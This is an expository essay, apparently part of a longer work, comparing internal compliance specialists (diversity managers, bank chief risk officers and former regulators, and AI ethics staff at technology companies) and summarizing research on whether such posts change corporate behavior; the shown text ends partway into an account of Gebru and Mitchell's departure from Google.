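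The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination but did not specify what employers had to do to comply. President John F. Kennedy's 1961 order that federal contractors take "affirmative action" against discrimination was no more specific. Congress did not create an agency with the power to set standards for employers, so hundreds of judges interpreted the law case by case. Dobbin (2009), in *Inventing Equal Opportunity*, argues that this vagueness made American companies do more than a clear law would have. They could not find out what would keep them out of court, so they tried to guess how the law would develop. French courts reinterpreted legislation less freely, and French firms did very little to comply with France's laws against discrimination.

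Most American managers took little notice of antidiscrimination law until enforcement grew in the early 1970s. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down hiring practices that excluded Black workers, even where nobody had proved an intent to discriminate. A year later the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles complaints, gained the power to sue employers. By the end of the decade, the number of civil rights suits had risen from several hundred a year to more than 5,000. Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* attributes the hiring of specialists to the law being actively enforced while its terms were unclear. Employers could not ignore the law, and it was too vague for them to comply by following a checklist.

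Personnel managers took over most of the work of putting the law into practice. Lawyers were reluctant to recommend remedies that no court had approved, while personnel managers needed a new role because unions, which had occupied much of their time, were declining. They offered practices they already knew, such as written job descriptions, performance evaluations and grievance procedures adapted from union contracts. They were already inside the company, and they used the law to promote programs they had long favored. By the end of the century the profession had grown tenfold, while the workforce had doubled.

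### Seven programs at 708 workplaces

Courts gave employers credit for these programs without evidence that they reduced discrimination. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) tested seven of the programs at 708 private workplaces, using data from 1971 to 2002. They asked each workplace when it had adopted each program, then matched the answers to employers' annual reports to the government on the race and sex of their staff.

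Kalev and colleagues compared the makeup of each workplace's management in years with and without the program. They adjusted for nationwide changes from year to year and for the workplace's size, lawsuits and local supply of workers. Comparing each workplace with itself kept companies that had always been unusually welcoming to women from distorting the result.

They measured the odds that a manager came from a given group, which is the share of managers from that group divided by the share from everyone else. If 20% of managers are white women, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. The model gives each program a coefficient *b*, and the percentage change in the odds is (e^*b* − 1) × 100. For diversity committees and Black women, *b* was 0.242, so the odds that a manager was a Black woman rose by 27%. The table shows the average change in odds while a workplace had each program.

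| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking programs | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
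| Mentoring programs | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

Affirmative action plans, committees and full-time staff all make someone responsible for progress, and they brought the broadest gains. In an affirmative action plan, an employer compares its workforce with the available workers each year and sets goals. Federal rules also require contractors to put a staff member in charge. Training and ratings, which are meant to correct managers' biases, were the least effective. Yet by 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered training and only 11% had full-time diversity staff. Training shows a means-ends gap, since a company could send every manager to the course and still have no more women or Black people in management.

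Even the better programs had small effects in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a diversity committee, Black women's share of management rose from 1.4% to 1.8%. Full-time staff raised Black men's share from 2.1% to 2.4%. The government reports put nearly all managers in one category, so they can't show whether anyone reached senior management.

Companies chose which programs to adopt, which leaves some doubt about whether the programs caused the changes in management. A new chief executive who wanted more women in management might appoint a diversity manager and promote several women in the same year. Kalev and colleagues found little sign that change had begun two or three years before a program, and they got similar results when they left out workplaces that never adopted it. These checks make the findings more credible, but they don't rule out a common cause such as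 a new chief executive.

### Responsibility alongside other programs

Training, ratings, networking and mentoring all worked better for at least one group in workplaces that also had a diversity plan, a committee or full-time staff. Mentoring had no clear effect on Black women's odds where nobody was responsible for diversity, but adding the study's coefficients gives a rise of about 35% where somebody was. Networking programs lowered Black men's odds by 16% where nobody was responsible and by about 5% where somebody was. Training had no clear effect on white women's odds without someone responsible, but raised them by about 7% with someone in that role. This may be because a person who has to watch the figures notices when a program isn't working. However, each program improved mainly for one group.

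Outside enforcement mattered too. After a discrimination lawsuit, white women's odds rose by 15%, and Black women's and Black men's odds rose by less. Government compliance reviews of contractors raised the odds for white women and Black men by about 8%. Training lowered white women's odds by 9% at companies without federal contracts but raised them by 11% at federal contractors. Kalev and colleagues suggest that contractors did better because government requirements led them to put someone in charge of compliance. The pattern resembles Taylor's account of environmental analysts, who had more influence when outsiders could punish their agency.

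All of this evidence is more about posts than about the professional backgrounds of the people in them. Kalev and colleagues recorded whether a workplace had full-time diversity staff but not what those staff had done before, so a lifelong personnel officer and a former civil rights campaigner would have counted the same.

Committees usually consisted of existing employees from different departments, and they required no additional staff. But they did better than full-time specialists for white and Black women, and almost as well for Black men. An employer may therefore get much of the benefit without hiring anyone, by giving the duty to people it already has. Professional background could still matter in a way the study did not measure, because a committee brings together people with different training who would not otherwise discuss promotions.

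### How a company's policies become the meaning of the law

In *Working law*, the sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman gives a less hopeful account of what specialists do. A broad law leaves managers to decide what it means in daily practice. Their specialists create policies, offices and complaint procedures, which spread from company to company until people equate having them with obeying the law. Employers' lawyers then cite them in court, and judges come to accept them as evidence that the company did not discriminate. Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organizations a law regulates help determine what it requires.

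The specialists also recast the law's purpose to suit the company. They turn a ban on racial discrimination into a program to value "diversity", which may include differences in how people dress, and they treat racism as poor communication between colleagues. A manager can sincerely support such a program without changing whom they promote.

This objection is harder to answer than the complaint that companies ignore their specialists. A company might hire specialists, give them a budget and do everything they recommend. But if the specialists had to weaken the rule to win that support, the people it was meant to protect may be no better off. Recoupling would still have succeeded by one measure, because the company's practice would match the rule as the company understands it.

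Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that courts had come to treat such structures as signs of compliance. In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used a sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 to examine how this affected who won. They counted a judge as deferring to a policy if the judge treated its existence as evidence of fairness without seriously examining whether it worked.

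One of their examples is *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a case from 2000 in which an employee accused her supervisor of harassment. The company's complaint procedure told her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court ruled for the company anyway, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

Trial courts deferred to at least one company policy in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Each policy that a judge deferred to reduced the employee's odds of winning anything by about two thirds. The odds fell only slightly more when a judge had examined a policy and found it adequate. Deference made the most difference with liberal judges, who were otherwise more likely than conservatives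 to side with employees.

A judge could decide for the employer first and then cite a policy to justify the decision. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because they found the same link when employers asked to win without a trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences against the employee. But written opinions contain only the reasons judges chose to give. Some employees may also have had both weak cases and lawyers who never challenged the policy, which would make deference look more harmful than it was.

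Dobbin largely accepts Edelman's argument in his review of her book, *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*. He also highlights her findings that personnel and diversity specialists exaggerated companies' legal risk to sell them programs, and that employees' lawyers advise clients to drop a case when the employer can point to such a program. Courts thus become less of a threat even in disputes that never reach a judge. This could eventually weaken the specialists themselves, because a diversity manager who warns that a promotion system may lead to a lawsuit has less influence if everyone knows that having a diversity office will satisfy judges.

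*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) replies to Edelman that managers' versions of a law do not always get in the way of equality, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks under what conditions symbolic structures might become effective. The comparison of workplaces suggests a partial answer, since the more successful programs made someone responsible for checking progress. Krieger and colleagues themselves accept that affirmative action plans with goals and timetables reduce inequality. Edelman's objection therefore seems strongest for policies that a company can show to a court without anyone having to measure their results.

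### Personnel managers and social responsibility managers

In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration cut back enforcement, which could have left equal opportunity specialists with little to do. They began to argue that their programs helped companies use talent efficiently, and they renamed "equal opportunity" programs "diversity management". Some of the programs had originally come from 1950s personnel manuals. In the 1990s the profession, by then mostly women, concentrated on family leave, flexible hours and sexual harassment. Dobbin found that even personnel managers forgot that many of their routine procedures had spread as ways to comply with civil rights law.

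The specialists drifted somewhat from the civil rights movement's main aim, ending discrimination against Black workers, as their attention moved elsewhere. But Dobbin also credits them with carrying on the movement's work inside companies. Commitment to equal opportunity attracted many women to the profession, and the new name helped the programs survive a hostile administration. It's also debatable which purpose the specialists drifted from, since companies had created many of these posts to avoid lawsuits, and the specialists never stopped promising to prevent them.

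Managers of corporate social responsibility (a company's voluntary efforts on matters such as pollution and working conditions) had almost the opposite experience. Risi and Wickert (2017), in *Reconsidering the 'Symmetry' Between Institutionalization and Professionalization*, question the usual assumption that a practice and the profession in charge of it strengthen each other. In the multinationals they studied, social responsibility managers helped establish the practice, but the companies sidelined them as it took hold. Something similar happened to the recycling coordinators at American colleges.

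Risi and Wickert propose conditions under which some groups manage to build a profession and others don't. The history of personnel managers suggests one likely reason for the difference, which is that the law kept creating new work for them, because somebody had to interpret every court ruling or new idea about discrimination. By contrast, a social responsibility manager who has taught the purchasing department to check its suppliers' working conditions may not have much more to teach it.

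The other explanation is that personnel managers already ran hiring and promotion procedures, so a new hiring rule added to their own department's duties. Social responsibility managers had to persuade other departments to change, and if they succeeded, those departments took over the work. These explanations are hard to test because the two professions differ in so many ways. But the second suggests that specialists who care about their careers have a reason not to make a rule part of everyone's job, even where that would be the best way to make it last.

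A company that hands the work over to its departments still needs a way to notice if they stop doing it. Social responsibility managers at the edge of the organization may be badly placed to notice. Personnel managers kept their central position, but they had an interest in presenting their own programs as successful.

### Removing diversity posts

If staff responsible for diversity caused the gains that Kalev and colleagues measured, then removing them should undo some of those gains. The 1971–2002 data can't show whether this happens, because workplaces rarely discontinued a program. The Reagan years aren't a good test either, since many of the specialists stayed and defended their work.

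The situation has changed since 2025, as companies have lost a legal reason to keep diversity posts and have cut some of them. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the 1965 order that had required federal contractors to take affirmative action. That month Meta told employees it would no longer have a team focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, and it moved its chief diversity officer to a role in accessibility and engagement.

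The number of diversity jobs that companies have cut is a poor guide to how much their practices have changed. A company may drop the word "diversity" from job titles but keep much of the work, as many did with "equal opportunity" in the 1980s. It may also keep a diversity office that no longer has any influence.

Practices that have become ordinary personnel work, such as advertising vacancies openly and writing job descriptions, are the most likely to survive because they no longer depend on a diversity manager to defend them. Setting goals and checking each department's promotions seem more vulnerable because they need someone with the time and authority to do them, yet they are closer to what worked best at the 708 workplaces.

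To measure the effect of the cuts, researchers would need to track who gets hired and promoted at companies that removed their diversity managers and at similar companies that kept them. The results would still be difficult to interpret, because the political pressure that led a company to dismiss its diversity manager could also have changed its promotions directly, and because the makeup of management changes slowly when most jobs don't fall vacant in a given year.

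## Risk officers and former regulators at banks

A bank's chief risk officer's job is to limit the lending and trading that the bank makes its money from, whereas few diversity managers have any say over what their company sells. Banks are therefore the nearest commercial precedent for risk posts at AI developers. The evidence from banks conflicts. Those with a chief risk officer held more of the riskiest derivatives in the years around the 2008 financial crisis, but those whose risk staff had high standing came through the crisis better than others.

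### What a chief risk officer does

A bank's chief risk officer looks at risk across the whole bank, while the heads of lending and trading each see their own part. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) quotes a speech by Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, on why banks need this wider view. Bernanke said some senior managers knew about the subprime mortgages on their own books but not about their further exposure through off-balance-sheet vehicles, trading partners and complex securities. A chief risk officer should add up such exposures, set limits on them, and warn the chief executive and the board when the total is too high.

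Of the large American banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, 40% had a chief risk officer or an equivalent in 1994, and all did by 2008. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), which summarizes a talk by Frank Dobbin, presents many of these appointments as a response to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco. But the law can't be the whole reason, because 82% of the banks in the sample already had such an officer in 2001. Ellul and Yerramilli also point to banks' losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 and to a 1999 law that loosened the restrictions on what banks could do.

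Regulation may have done more to raise the officers' rank. The sociologist Kim Pernell told the University of Toronto that many banks responded to new rules in the early 2000s by making their risk experts top executives to show compliance. If so, Meyer and Rowan would expect the post to have little effect on decisions. Ellul and Yerramilli tested the same possibility, that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors while traders and executives keep the real power. In Pernell's own research, the new executives did seem to affect decisions, but for the worse.

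### Riskier derivatives at banks with a risk officer

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) examined the derivatives that the 157 largest American banks held between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives, which carry the risk that the other party won't pay or that the bank can't get out of the contract at its expected value. These banks were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

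JP Morgan promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and by 2008 the debt underlying its credit derivatives had grown more than twentyfold. The whole market was booming in those years, so one bank's growth is weak evidence. The comparison across 157 banks matters much more.

Pernell and colleagues think the officers favored these contracts because of beliefs their profession had adopted. Risk managers had gained influence in the turbulent 1980s by promising to prevent disasters. In the boom of the 1990s, fewer executives worried about disasters, so risk managers began to promise higher profits for the risk a bank took. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that risk managers proposed shrinking banks' financial cushions because they thought the cushions did nothing for shareholders.

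Maximizing risk-adjusted return sounds cautious, and an invented example shows why it may not be. A simple version of the measure is:

risk-adjusted return = expected profit ÷ possible loss in a bad year

Suppose two trades are each expected to earn $2 million, but one could lose $10 million and the other $20 million. Their ratios of expected profit to possible loss are 0.2 and 0.1, so a risk officer who uses this measure will rightly prefer the first trade. If the bank then triples that trade, it expects to earn $6 million and could lose $30 million. The ratio is still 0.2, but the bank could now lose more than it could have on the trade the officer rejected. The measure also depends on an estimate of the possible loss, which can be too low for a new kind of derivative because its short history includes few losses.

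Personnel managers had exaggerated the legal danger to employers, whereas risk officers offered banks a way to comply that also promised more profit. The profession had changed its aim before most of its members became executives, so banks hired people who already wanted something other than what regulators had in mind. This is therefore not quite drift in the sense used for other specialists.

A bank that plans to expand into credit derivatives has good reason to appoint a risk officer first, so Pernell and colleagues' finding does not by itself show that the officers caused the growth. *CROs mean more debt, says study* describes a similar selection problem in Robert Hoyt and André Liebenberg's study of 26 American companies, which suggested that a new chief risk officer might be a sign of weakness. In *The Rise of Risky Derivatives*, Dobbin (2016) also holds chief executives and fund managers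 partly responsible.

Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but got into much less trouble with derivatives, and nobody seems to have fully explained why. Pernell suggests that the Canadian officers may have had different aims, or that chief executives and institutional investors there kept them under better control.

### When other managers leave caution to the expert

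Pernell and colleagues propose another mechanism that would operate even if the risk officer were cautious. Psychologists call people's tendency to behave worse after doing something they feel good about "moral licensing". For example, someone might order dessert because they went to the gym. Pernell and colleagues suggest that organizations do something similar, which they call "organizational licensing". Once a bank has a senior expert in charge of risk, its trading desk managers may assume that the expert is dealing with the problem and police their own behavior less closely.

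Appointing a risk expert could plausibly make a bank's other managers less cautious, because a head of trading who used to worry about the bank's total exposure now has a colleague whose job is to worry about it. The change would be hard to notice, since each manager becomes only a little less cautious and nobody decides that the bank as a whole should take more risk. If the expert has too few staff to replace all the checks that other people have dropped, the bank could end up less safe than before the appointment.

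The pattern in the derivatives seems to fit the officers' aims better than it fits licensing. Managers who had become careless might have bought more futures and forwards too, and they didn't. But these older contracts may have offered less extra profit. To separate the explanations, researchers would need data on managers' own behavior, such as how often they turned down a trade or reported a concern before and after the appointment.

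The bank's remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the officer's aims are at fault, the bank can hire someone with different training. If managers have become less careful because an expert is in charge, a better expert won't help much, and the bank has to keep each manager answerable for the risks on their own desk.

### Measuring the officer's power

Ellul and Yerramilli recorded whether banks had a risk officer and tried to measure how much the officer mattered. They read the annual filings of 72 listed banks, which held 78% of American banking assets in 2007, and built an index from six facts about each bank in each year from 1994 to 2009.

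| Part of the index | Average across banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 81% |
| The officer is an executive officer | 40% |
| The officer is among the five best-paid executives | 21% |
| The officer's pay (without stock or options) as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance | 31% |
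| The risk committee meets more often than the average one | 44% |

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six items using principal component analysis, which sets the weights from how the items vary together, not by the researchers' choice. Some of the pay figures are estimates, because companies have to publish pay for only their five best-paid executives. When the risk officer was not among them, the researchers assumed the officer earned just less than the fifth.

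Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the typical bank this was 4.7%. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better returns for shareholders. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, which is a fairly large difference between banks, was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against reading too much into the exact size of this effect.

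The results were weaker for the products at the center of the crisis. In an earlier version of the paper, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that high-scoring banks held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives. In the 2012 version, the difference in mortgage securities was no longer statistically significant after a fuller adjustment for bank size, and there was no clear difference in derivatives trading.

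The board may also have mattered more than the risk officer. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the parts of the index, lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns during the crisis were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee. The officer's relative pay was linked mainly to profits. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither part had a clear effect on its own. Their paper is good evidence for strong oversight of risk as a whole, but much weaker evidence for well-paid risk officers.

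Still, some evidence suggests that an officer's standing matters. Ellul and Yerramilli cite research by Benjamin Keys and colleagues, who found that fewer borrowers defaulted on mortgages from lenders whose risk manager received a larger share of top executives' pay. Ellul and Yerramilli also mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac who tried to alert senior managers to the dangers of subprime loans but could not restrain the managers.

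### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk staff

A cautious bank might both avoid risk and give its risk staff high rank, without either causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli tried three ways of addressing this possibility.

They first compared each bank with itself over time, as Kalev and colleagues did with workplaces, using data from 1995 to 2010. A one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's index went with a 13% fall in its tail risk the next year. For a typical bank, this would reduce the average fall on its worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

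But a bank can also become more cautious over time, and a worried chief executive might cut risk and promote the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for something that would strengthen a bank's risk function without otherwise affecting its later risk. They used the average rise in the index at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000 to predict each bank's own index from 2001 on. Banks with a higher predicted index again had lower tail risk. The method assumes that what similar banks did after the Russian crisis affected a bank's later risk only through its own risk function. That is questionable, because banks of similar size often share lines of business and face similar supervision. The average rise at similar banks was also a somewhat weak predictor by the usual statistical standard.

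The remaining test accounted for each bank's tail risk in the two previous years, in case past losses had led to both lower risk and stronger controls. The result held again, but the standard check on this method gave a perfect score, which statisticians often take as a sign that the model uses too many instruments for the check to be informative.

Together, these tests make it less likely that the whole pattern comes from cautious banks choosing strong risk staff. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations are partly true and very difficult to separate.

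Their evidence on the 1998 crisis suggests that culture is hard to change. Banks that did badly that year had weaker risk functions afterward and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Risk functions also tended to be weaker at banks with long-serving chief executives and stronger at banks with more independent directors. This fits Westphal and Zajac's finding that companies were more likely to leave a policy unimplemented when executives had power over the board.

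### Banks that hire former regulators

Unlike most risk officers, a former bank examiner has worked for the people who enforce the rules. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied what happened when American financial firms hired former regulators as executives or directors between 2001 and 2015. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, their sample included 994 listed firms, 31% of which had at least one former regulator in a senior post.

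In the quarter after a firm hired someone from an agency that regulated it, the firm-specific volatility of its share price was about 7.5% lower than average. The firm also relied less on borrowed money and paid out less in dividends. The effect was mostly stronger when the recruit came from an agency that monitors banks' safety, such as the Federal Reserve, than when they came from one that polices markets. Firms with former regulators were also more likely to have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee.

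Critics of such hiring suspect that regulators go easy on a bank in return for a well-paid job there later. Liberty Street Economics (2015), the New York Fed's research blog, calls this the "quid pro quo" view and contrasts it with "regulatory schooling", in which banks pay for what people learned as regulators. Shive and Forster found little sign of fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. They could see only public actions, so they conclude merely that any trading of favors was not flagrant.

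Risk did not fall in the same way when firms hired executives who had never been regulators or who came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. It also did not fall when other bankers elected a bank's chief executive to the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank. Shive and Forster take this to mean that firms hire former regulators when they already see a need to reduce risk, perhaps because their regulator has told them to. If so, the new executive may be carrying out a decision that the bank had already made.

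The comparison with elected directors is rough, because a banker who attends Federal Reserve board meetings does not learn what an examiner learns in ten years of inspecting banks. An effect within a single quarter is also surprising, since a bank can hardly change how it judges loans in that time. However, it can cut its dividend that quickly, and investors can change their minds the same day. Share prices rose by an average of 0.6% when firms announced these hires, after adjusting for the rest of the industry. Some of the calmer trading that followed may have come from investors' confidence in the recruit. The fall in leverage is better evidence that the firms themselves had changed.

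### Risk posts that the law required

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a better test possible because it set rules for which banks had to act. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used these requirements as a natural experiment and found that the requirements had no causal effect on how much risk banks took.

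Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for board committees in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* They found no fall in risk at banks that Dodd-Frank had forced to set up a risk committee. Banks that had chosen to have one before the law did have lower risk, especially if the committee's members knew more about the subject.

The law required each committee to have an independent head and at least one expert, to include only members who understood risk management, and to meet every quarter. The forced banks may therefore have done more than comply for show. Stulz and colleagues' interviews also suggest that committees actively monitor managers rather than merely approve their proposals, though people who serve on a committee are likely to think well of it. Stulz and colleagues believe that the tasks regulators assign to the committees interfere with this monitoring.

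Other explanations are less discouraging. Bank supervision in general became much stricter after 2010, so a new committee may have had less excess risk to remove. A bank that manages risk better may also sensibly decide to take more of it. But if the law was meant to make banks less likely to fail, a committee that leaves total risk unchanged has done little to achieve that.

### Whether the studies disagree

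Much of the apparent conflict disappears when one looks at what each group of researchers measured.

| Study | Fact about the bank | Measure of risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pernell and colleagues | It has a chief risk officer | Derivatives it holds | More of the riskier kinds |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Its risk officer and board committee have high standing | Falls in share price, bad loans | Lower |
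| Shive and Forster | It has just hired a former regulator | Share price volatility, leverage | Lower |
| Stulz and colleagues | It chose, or had to set up, a board risk committee | Risk of the bank | Lower if it chose to, no fall if forced |

By 2006, 96% of the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, so having one could hardly explain why some banks did so much worse than others in the crisis. Differences in how much power those officers had could still explain it.

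The studies also disagree less about individual banks than one might expect. The University of Toronto's examples of banks whose risky derivatives grew sharply after they took on a chief risk officer include JP Morgan and Wells Fargo. Both also scored among the highest on Ellul and Yerramilli's index before the crisis, and Wells Fargo had the top score. Citigroup, which needed an enormous government rescue, scored well below average. So a bank could hold many more derivatives and still have strong oversight, which may have helped it avoid the worst losses. The match between scores and outcomes is far from perfect, since Wachovia scored above average but had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008.

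Pernell and colleagues believe that giving risk experts more power made banks more dangerous because of what those experts wanted, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli's index gives a bank a higher score for a powerful risk officer whatever the officer's aims. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, by the management researcher Anette Mikes, shows that these aims varied. Some risk departments wanted to be an expert voice in major decisions, while others wanted to build risk measures into how the bank judged performance. None of these studies made the ideal comparison, which would be between equally powerful officers with different training.

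The weakest arrangement may be a risk officer who has the title but little power. Other managers could become less careful because an expert is in charge, and the expert could not stop them. Ellul and Yerramilli report results consistent with this, but they did not test it.

### The officer's authority since the crisis

Even a bank with strong oversight can lose control of a trading desk. In 2012 JP Morgan lost about $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in its London office. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that the bank had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee at the time.

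Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, while interest rates were rising, and it failed in March 2023. Before the post fell vacant, the bank had already bought many of the long-term bonds that ruined it, but the vacancy still drew a lot of criticism. James Lam, a risk consultant, told Banking Dive that the bank had lacked a strong and independent risk officer. When Lam chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, he tried to get a written rule barring the chief executive from hiring or firing the risk officer, or changing the officer's pay, without the committee's approval.

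Lam's rule would protect an officer who resists pressure to increase profits, but it would do nothing about an officer who agrees with the chief executive that the job is to make more money. Pernell says that risk officers have mostly turned away from risky derivatives since the crisis but still try to maximize risk-adjusted returns. *The ever-expanding role of chief risk officer* (Hintze, 2025), in the American Bankers Association's magazine, describes a job that now covers many nonfinancial risks, is part of a bank's leadership, and comes with pressure to increase profits. Similar pressure led risk managers to change their aims in the 1990s.

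## Ethics staff at technology companies

Technology companies first hired specialists to restrain their own AI between about 2016 and 2023, with job titles such as "AI ethics" or "responsible AI". Few of these specialists seem to have ranked nearly as high as a bank's chief risk officer. Google and Microsoft broke up two of the best-known teams, but the work has continued in other forms. Several groups of researchers interviewed the staff during those years.

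### Who the staff were

Technology companies created most of their ethics jobs in response to scandal. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had taken it up as a personal mission. Nearly all cited outside pressure as a main reason their roles existed. The scandals of the time included Cambridge Analytica's part in the 2016 US election and facial recognition that made more errors on some racial groups than on others. Companies wanted someone to turn such criticism into steps that engineers could follow. One interviewee had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for rejecting problematic clients.

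Most of these interviewees had a background in computer science. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports a different mix among 26 people at 19 organizations: ten had studied social science, eight computer science, seven law and policy, and one economics. The researchers found participants through referrals, so these figures are a poor guide to the occupation as a whole.

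Many of these 26 specialists were not newcomers. Only 15 had an official responsible-AI role, and seven of those had moved into it from another job in the same organization. The other 11 volunteered on top of their normal work. The first wave is therefore a weaker test of hiring from another profession than the budget agency's statisticians were.

### Taking on the company's assumptions

Metcalf and colleagues argue that ethics staff tended to accept three beliefs that had caused the trouble: that talented engineers can judge hard questions for themselves, that any problem has a technical solution, and that the market sets the limit on what a company can do. Staff who shared these beliefs looked for checklists and software tools, and for practices that would not hurt profits. A team that completed the checklist could then conclude that it had dealt with ethics. Metcalf and colleagues cite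 Pernell's research on bank risk officers as a warning that such procedures can backfire.

The New Guard at the Bureau of Reclamation had blind spots that came from their own training. The ethics staff, by contrast, seem to have shared many of the incumbents' blind spots, as one would expect if companies filled the posts with computer scientists from the same industry.

Some of this may have been tactical. An interviewee in a later study, whom the researchers call Kate, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and told them she was there to help them make a better product. It is hard to tell from an interview whether someone has adopted the company's view or only its vocabulary. It was also hard to tell with the sustainability managers at American colleges.

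Companies seldom talk about products they decided not to launch, so outsiders hear less about ethics staff's successes than about the scandals they failed to prevent.

### Launches, metrics and reorganizations

Kate's interview comes from *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which used the idea of decoupling to study what happened to ethics staff at work. The researchers conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers, but also with four people in machine learning who did not specialize in ethics. They had contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may therefore leave out the most frightened employees, but people with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk.

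The staff mostly found their colleagues friendly but ran into trouble when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they often consulted ethics staff only after engineers had trained the model, when any serious change would mean a delay. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would defend the team when it got in the way of a launch. A director at a large company, whom the researchers call Siva, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

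Ethics staff also lacked numbers to set against revenue and monthly users. James, an intern, worked on a team that had to show that its company, which depended on keeping people engaged, would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who tried a fairness tool asked whether the target was 80% or 85%, a question that often had no clear answer in law or research. Measuring progress was easier for diversity managers, who could at least count promotions.

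Frequent reorganization was a further obstacle, and one that hardly appears in the older cases. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out which projects earlier staff had already tried. Product teams suffered from reorganizations too, so nobody need have intended to weaken the ethics staff. But specialists without authority depend on knowing whom to ask and on having earned that person's trust, and a reorganization can destroy both in a day. Tilcsik's statisticians needed about ten years in a stable hierarchy before they controlled the budget. It is hard to see how they could have managed it if the agency had redrawn its departments every few months. (OpenAI has also reorganized its safety teams repeatedly.)

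Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. Six replies are weak evidence, but the knowledge managers Vo and colleagues described were just as easy to overlook.

### The cost of objecting

No procedure required a product team to listen, so somebody had to choose to object, and that person bore the risk. Companies promoted people for meeting launch dates and improving metrics. An interviewee called Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company and left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower one day, with no protection. Ali and colleagues found that the pressure was often worse for people from marginalized groups, who were more likely to feel they had to speak up. Rakova and colleagues noticed similar strain a few years earlier.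 Some of the people they interviewed in late 2019 had left their organizations by October 2020.

When Rakova and colleagues asked what would help, people mostly wanted their companies to stop relying on personal courage. They wanted ethics reviews before every release, ethical goals in product teams' performance measures, and recognition of ethics work in their own evaluations. Participants in a separate workshop at a machine learning conference went further and proposed a power to veto an AI system, which staff committees, investors and board members could all use and no other consideration could override. These proposals come from people with an interest in the matter, and nobody has compared companies that adopted them with companies that didn't.

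A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees already worked under something similar. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project, and a committee had to approve the product if the assessment identified a "sensitive use". Participants usually liked this.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the winter of 2020–21. According to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021), a senior manager told Gebru in November 2020 to retract a paper she had written with Mitchell and others. The paper criticized large language models, which Google used in its search engine.

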